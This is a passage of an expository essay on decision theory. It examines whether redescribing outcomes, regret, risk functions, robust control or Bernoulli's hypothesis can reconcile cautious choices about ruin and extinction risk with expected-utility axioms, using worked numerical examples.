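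## What a fitted utility function shows about the disagreement

The explorer who stays home in the autumn because of a danger she survived in the spring can also answer her critics in another way. She can say that $100,000 earned within her risk limit and $100,000 earned beyond it are different outcomes, and that she values the second less. If the outcomes are described this way, she maximizes expected utility after all. Nearly anyone who avoids ruin by an unorthodox rule can say the same, so it matters how much this answer proves.

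### Adding regret to the outcome

Suppose a baker can keep her bakery as it is or borrow money to expand it. The loan gives her a 94% chance of a larger bakery and a 6% chance of bankruptcy. On a scale from 0 for bankruptcy to 1 for the larger bakery, her present bakery has utility 0.92. The loan has the higher expected utility, 0.94, but she turns it down.

Then a rich aunt falls ill, giving the baker an even chance of inheriting enough to expand without a loan. She must decide about the loan before she finds out whether she will inherit, and this time she signs. The risk-weighted agent switched in the same way when a coin toss might give her the better state anyway. In each case, no utility function on the three outcomes fits both choices.

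A defender of expected utility can fit both choices by splitting bankruptcy into two outcomes. If the baker gambled away a secure living, she would never forgive herself, and this regret lowers her utility by a further 0.5. If her future depended on her aunt's will anyway, she would blame bad luck and feel no regret.

| Situation | Cost of regret after bankruptcy | Keep the bakery as it is | Take the loan |
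|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance in prospect | 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| No inheritance in prospect | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Even chance of an inheritance | 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Even chance of an inheritance | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.955 |

The baker's choices match the second and third rows, so the fit depends on her feeling regret in one situation and none in the other. That is hard to justify, because if the loan ruins her, she knows in both situations that she would still have her bakery if she had turned the loan down. If regret lowers her utility by the same amount in both situations, whatever that amount is, she makes the same decision both times, because the chance of an inheritance halves the gap between the two options without changing which is better.

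Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, found the same problem in Allais's example. Allais's agent prefers 100 million francs for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Defenders of the axioms often relabel the 1% chance as "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin object that this leaves out other regrets, since someone who takes the certain 100 million may regret missing the 500 million. They then worked out every regret for an agent who minimizes her largest possible regret. Both of Allais's decisions produced the same table of regrets, so this agent never makes his pair of choices. One version of regret theory recovers the pair if the agent's two lotteries are drawn separately,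 but it then violates the axiom that the relabeling was supposed to protect.

Disappointment works better than regret. It compares a result with what the same option might have brought, while regret compares it with what another option would have brought. Suppose the baker subtracts from each result half of its shortfall below her option's average. With no inheritance in prospect, she values the loan at 0.912 and keeping the bakery at 0.92, so she keeps the bakery. With an even chance of an inheritance, she values the loan at 0.955 and the bakery at 0.950, so she signs. But the value of bankruptcy now depends on what else might have happened, which the independence axiom is meant to exclude. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of these feelings can reproduce Allais's choices or preserve the axiom, but not both.

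Neither feeling helps much with the gravest kinds of ruin. A bankrupt baker can regret her loan, but a dead person or an extinct species feels nothing. A defender who wants to redescribe those outcomes has to add some fact about the choice itself, such as that the risk was needless.

### What happens when any feature may count

If an outcome can include facts about the choice, a utility function can easily represent the 1% cap on the chance of ruin. We describe each outcome partly by the chance of ruin that the agent ran to get it. Every outcome of an option beyond the cap gets a utility of minus a million, and every other outcome gets a utility equal to the gain, so the expected utility of an option within the cap is its expected gain. The coin toss that led the capped agent to violate independence no longer produces a violation, because a gain of 100 from option A alone and a gain of 100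 from the toss between A and C are now different outcomes.

We can fit a utility function to almost any policy. We give each option a score, with higher scores for the options the agent prefers, and assign that score to every outcome the option can have. Each option's expected utility then equals its score, so the agent maximizes expected utility by choosing the option it prefers. The only exceptions are rankings that real numbers cannot represent, such as absolute priority for survival across a continuous range of risks. Even that ranking can be represented if the agent chooses among a finite list of options.

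If outcomes can be relabeled this way, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that with such relabeling "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that without limits on the interpretation of outcomes the theory becomes empty, both as a description of people and as advice to them. If every loan has its own kind of bankruptcy, we can't infer from the baker's refusal of one loan how risky she thinks it is, or what she will do when a bank offers her a smaller one. As Buchak points out in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a theorist with this much freedom can attribute any probabilities to the agent and adjust the utilities to match.

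Broome's limit is that we should separate two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It would let us separate outcomes by the baker's regret, because regret hurts. It is much less clear whether it lets us separate them by the cap. That depends on whether someone may rationally care that she got her 100 by running a 1.5% chance of ruin instead of a 1% chance, when she has escaped ruin either way. Critics of the cap say no and its followers say yes, so we have to settle the dispute about the cap before we can use Broome's limit to help settle it.

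Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the preference is consistent with the agent's other preferences, or that it is justified, which is a question far outside decision theory. Dreier's rule avoids this problem by asking what the agent actually prefers, but it is hard to apply, because someone may readily agree that she would have regretted losing a guaranteed fortune without agreeing that winning nothing with that regret is a different outcome from winning nothing without it.

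The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. He imagines someone who prefers one outcome to another, and will pay to get it, although rationality requires her to be indifferent between them. Under Broome's rule, both outcomes must have the same utility, so she violates expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she acts sensibly on a foolish desire. He accepts that any behavior then fits the theory, since we can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave that way. He thinks economists and philosophers are largely talking past each other, because economists want a function of material goods that predicts what people will buy, while philosophers want a function of everything the agent cares about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in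 decision theory* (2017) similarly holds that decision theory assumes a description of a choice contains everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot be used to judge whether the description is legitimate.

On Schwarz's usage, the reduction claim is true, except for the minor case of rankings that no numbers can express. The capped agent maximizes a utility function that includes her dislike of exceeding the cap, and her critic has a different function. But the critic can no longer call her incoherent, because on this usage nobody's behavior is incoherent. Fitting the function does not help settle whether a reasonable person would care about the cap.

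### Pettigrew's defense of redescription

A defender could try to avoid this emptiness by fixing in advance how risk may enter an outcome's utility. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. His method, which he also set out in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), replaces each outcome with a pair made up of the outcome and the option that produced it. The utility of the pair is the utility of the outcome received for certain, multiplied by

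[r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)] / (chance of this outcome)

where r is the agent's risk function. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that an option has a 30% chance of an outcome with utility 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. The three multipliers are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, so the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary probability-weighted average is 4.14, which is also the option's risk-weighted expected utility.

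Pettigrew gives a reason why a cautious person might value outcomes this way. She values the worst outcome more as the result of this option than as a guaranteed gift, because she was sure of getting at least that much and also had a chance of something better. The best outcome is worth less to her than the same thing for certain, because she needed luck to get it. The method doesn't allow just any policy, because the risk function determines every multiplier. Her preferences still fix her probabilities uniquely, and we can still predict her other choices from them.

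Buchak objected that decision theory is about choosing means to our ends, and that pairing an outcome with an option mixes the means into the end. Pettigrew replies with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone may rationally prefer that a firing squad, rather than she herself, kill a prisoner, although he dies either way. People therefore do care how outcomes come about. The outcome received for certain can still serve as the end, and the multiplier adjusts its value for the risk. This answers Buchak's objection well.

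Buchak concedes that Pettigrew has also found a consistent way of assigning the utilities, which she had doubted was possible. But she has a stronger objection. Moving the zero point of the original utilities changes none of the agent's choices, yet it changes the order of the new utilities:

| Original utilities | New utility of the worst outcome | New utility of the middle outcome | New utility of the best outcome |
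|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences, but the best outcome comes last in the first row, second in the second row and first in the third. We therefore cannot tell from the new numbers how the agent ranks these outcomes.

The objection is especially damaging when we want to know how bad someone thinks ruin is. Suppose an agent with the risk function p² is offered a gamble with a 94% chance of the better state and a 6% chance of ruin. If ruin has utility 0 and the better state 1, Pettigrew's method leaves ruin at 0 and lowers the better state to 0.94. It seems that she refuses the gamble because winning by luck pleases her less. If we instead put the better state at 0 and ruin at −1, the better state stays at 0 and ruin falls to −1.94. Now it seems that she refuses because ruin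 is almost twice as bad when she has gambled for it. Which explanation we get depends entirely on where we put the zero, and she can't tell us where it belongs. Buchak's account keeps her utilities, her probabilities and her attitude to risk separate, and each has a recognizable role in her choices.

Buchak's theory still faces questions about how to describe outcomes. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg's argument that money is itself a gamble over the things it may bring. If so, the outcomes in Allais's example are lotteries too, which makes it hard to show that his agent maximizes risk-weighted expected utility.

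### Beliefs that look like values

Suppose everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, and one utility function fits all of an agent's choices. The function may still misrepresent what she values, because choices alone do not separate her values from her beliefs.

Two members of a hypothetical safety committee, Irene and Paul, vote on an experiment with a benefit worth 0.5. Irene thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000, while Paul thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of an accident with a loss of 100. Each calculates an expected loss of 1, so both vote no. An observer who assumed that Paul shared Irene's estimate of the odds would conclude that he also put the loss at 1,000, ten times his actual estimate.

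An expected utility calculation multiplies the probability of each event by the utility of what happens in it, and the choice depends on these products. If we multiply the probability of an accident by ten and divide the utilities if one happens by ten, the products stay the same. The probability of no accident must then fall from 99.9% to 99%, but raising the utilities without an accident by about 0.9% offsets this. The two representations then agree on every choice in which the committee can't affect the chance of an accident.

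Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, assuming that a prize is worth the same whichever event brings it. We could then offer Paul a choice between $10 if the accident happens and $10 if someone draws the one red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he prefers the bet on the accident, he must think the accident has more than a 1 in 100 chance.

This inference fails if Paul's utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the utility of a prize depends on the circumstances in which he receives it. Ten dollars may mean more to him after an accident that has cost him his savings, and nothing if the accident has killed him. After extinction, nobody is left to collect the bet, so Paul would prefer the bet on the ball however likely he thought extinction was. The usual method of measuring beliefs therefore fails for the worst form of ruin.

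Choices about known changes in risk could still distinguish the two. If a device were certain to lower the chance of an accident by 1 in 2,000, Irene would pay up to 0.5 for it and Paul only 0.05. Real committees seldom get such an offer, because nobody knows how much a safety measure lowers the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

A person may also distrust her own probabilities. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for policymakers in this position, known as *robust control*. Strzalecki, in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the motive as a reluctance to trust any probabilistic model fully. The policymaker starts with her best model p and judges each option as if an opponent could replace p with the alternative model q that makes the option look worst. To keep the opponent from choosing absurd models, she adds back a charge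 that grows with the distance between q and p:

value of an option = the minimum over q of [average outcome under q + θ × D(q, p)]

Here D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a lower θ means that she trusts p less. The minimum has a simple formula. If x is the outcome, it always equals

−θ ln E[exp(−x/θ)]

where the expected value E uses her best model p. This expression rises whenever the expected value of −exp(−x/θ) rises. She therefore ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would if she trusted p completely and had the concave utility function −exp(−x/θ). Eden and colleagues credit Strzalecki with establishing this equivalence and extend it to more general problems of long-run growth, in which an agent who has no doubts about her model chooses as if she had them.

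Suppose a policy has an estimated 1% probability of causing a disaster worth −500 and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected loss is 5. A planner who trusts the estimate and has the utility function −exp(−x/100) considers the policy as bad as a certain loss of about 91. Another planner values outcomes in proportion to x but doubts the estimate, with θ = 100. Her worst-case model raises the probability of disaster to 60%, which gives an average outcome of −300. Adding the penalty of 209 for departing that far from the estimate brings her valuation to about −91 as well.

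The two planners will always make the same choice as long as they trust all the estimates to the same degree, but they would give different reasons. The first is unwilling to gamble with outcomes this bad. The second would be nearly as willing to take the risk as an expected-value maximizer if someone convinced her that the 1% figure was right.

We can sometimes distinguish a planner who doubts only unreliable estimates from one with a concave utility by offering them risks with known odds. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, which Baccelli and Mongin also discuss, uses an urn with one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than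 black and the second implies the reverse. These people seem to dislike unknown odds. If a machine with a long record caused the disaster in exactly one trial in 100, the planner who doubts only unreliable estimates would accept the policy for any benefit above 5, but the planner with the concave utility would still demand 91.

Nobody has such a machine for nuclear war or a new pathogen. If two governments disagree about a dangerous technology, they may behave as if they had different utilities for ruin when they actually disagree about the odds or about how reliable the experts are. Better evidence could bring them to agree if they disagree about the odds, but not if one of them minds extinction more.

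### Whether utility measures how good outcomes are

If people agree on the odds and trust them, whether their disagreement must be about values depends on what Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as much good on average. If the hypothesis is true and she ranks lotteries by how good they are for her, the utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measures how good the outcomes are for her, apart from the choice of zero and scale.

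Two advisers agree that the present world contains 90 units of welfare, that a better one would contain 100, and that ruin would leave none. They also agree that a unit of welfare is equally good whoever gets it and whenever it comes. A policy has a 94% chance of creating the better world and a 6% chance of bringing ruin. The bold adviser averages welfare itself, gets 94, and recommends the policy. The cautious adviser averages the square root of welfare. She gets a utility of 9.49 for the present world and an expected utility of 9.4 for the policy, so she recommends against it.

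If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the cautious adviser is wrong about her own values. She says the present world is 90% as good as the better one, measured from ruin, but her choices show that she considers it 94.9% as good. If the hypothesis is false, 90% can be her true valuation. She then agrees with her colleague about how good and how likely each outcome is, and they differ only in their attitude to risk.

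The best argument for the hypothesis is that quantities of goodness have no clear meaning by themselves. The cautious adviser says the fall from the present world to ruin is nine times as large as the step up to the better world, yet she demands odds of almost 19 to 1 before she will risk it. A critic can fairly ask what the nine measures if it doesn't guide her choices between lotteries.

She can answer that her measure of goodness guides her when there is no risk. She would give up 10 units for one generation to gain 11 for another, and she would divide medicine between two villages by the same arithmetic. Comparisons like these support the measure without relying on lotteries. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then the claim that this measure agrees with the one we get from lotteries. It may be true, but the four axioms don't establish it, because they guarantee only that some function fits her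 choices between lotteries. A defender who infers from the theorem that the two advisers must value the outcomes differently has assumed the hypothesis without saying so.

The same issue faces a utilitarian who adopts a concave function to escape the doubling gamble. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about welfare, but this doesn't follow from the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more welfare. The square root of total welfare ranks certain outcomes in the same order as the total does. Risk neutrality follows only if we add Bernoulli's hypothesis or some other principle about risk.

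One principle of that kind comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if a planner and everyone affected obey the axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. We can see what the principle excludes by imagining 1,000 people who each have 90 units of welfare and are risk-neutral about their own welfare. Each is offered a 94% chance of 100 units and a 6% chance of nothing.

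If the 1,000 people win or lose independently, the total will almost certainly be close to 94,000, and a planner who averages the square root of the total accepts the offer. If they all win or lose together, there is a 6% chance that nothing is left, and she refuses. Each person faces the same odds in both cases and would like to accept in both, but the planner overrules them in the second because she cares whether they all lose together.

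Many people who fear extinction care about this too, and some will see it as a reason to reject Harsanyi's principle. But a utilitarian who accepts the concave function should say which of two claims she is making. She may mean that a second Earth adds less good than the first, in which case she no longer thinks that every life counts equally. Or she may mean that it adds just as much good but we should still not gamble for it. The second claim is about risk, and she needs an argument for it beyond her theory of value. Eden and colleagues treat what attitude to risk policymakers should adopt as a normative question, separate from how people in fact choose.

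### One curve with several reasons behind it

People who agree on a utility function may have different reasons for using it, and those reasons matter when circumstances change. For example, four women who each manage 100 ducats might all have used logarithmic utility for years and made the same choices about bets that compound.

Anna uses it because each additional ducat gives her less pleasure than the last. Bella enjoys every ducat equally, but she needs capital for her business, and the first ducats bring in more future profit than later ones. Clara wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Dora would happily risk her own money, but the 100 ducats belong to an orphan in her care, and she thinks she owes him caution.

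Someone now offers each of them a fair coin toss that adds 50 ducats or takes away 40. With logarithmic utility, the toss is a bad bet because its expected utility is 4.55, compared with 4.61 for keeping the money.

| Manager | Change in circumstances | Response to the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Any | Refuses, since her pleasure in money has not changed |
| Bella | She is closing the business tomorrow and will spend what she has | Accepts, since she gains 5 ducats on average |
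| Clara | All her future bets will add or subtract fixed sums | Accepts, since her wealth now grows fastest if she is risk-neutral |
| Dora | The orphan grows up and tells her to take the risk | Accepts, since she no longer has a duty to refuse |

Before these changes, an observer would have had no reason to suspect that the four differed. If he had concluded that they all had the same taste for risk, he would have wrongly predicted three of the four responses.

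An economist can also make the opposite mistake and infer different tastes in people who have the same aim. In the theory of Peters and Adamou, the wage earner and the investor both want the fastest growth, but fitting a utility curve to each would suggest that their tastes differ. Likewise, a retiree who minimizes her chance of running out of money looks more cautious when her life expectancy falls, although her aim has not changed.

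How to argue with each person also depends on her reasons. There is little to say against Anna's pleasure in money. Bella may have misjudged her future profits, and an accountant might correct her. Clara's case depends on whether her bets compound and whether a short-lived person should care about the very long run. Changing Dora's mind would take an ethical argument that a guardian is permitted to take more risk.

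The differences are sharper when ruin would affect everyone. Suppose two officials behave as if the utility of human extinction were −999, on a scale where the status quo is 0 and a better state is 1. They both reject any experiment that offers the better state with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. One official is concerned about the future lives that extinction would prevent, so she would accept more risk if she came to believe that the future would be short or miserable. The other thinks extinction is only a tenth as bad, with a utility of about −99, but believes that a government may not expose people to more than a slight danger without their consent. If the public voted for the experiment, he would accept a risk of up to 1 in 100.

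Now suppose the country already enjoys the better state, and astronomers discover an asteroid with a 1 in 500 chance of destroying humanity. The only defense costs so much that it would return the country to the status quo. Doing nothing gives a 99.8% chance of the better state and a 0.2% chance of ruin, the same lottery as an experiment that both officials would reject. The official who counts future lives gives this lottery an expected utility of −1.0 and pays for the defense. Her colleague's duty not to impose danger doesn't apply, because he didn't create the threat. With ruin at −99, he values doing nothing at 0.8 and votes against the defense.
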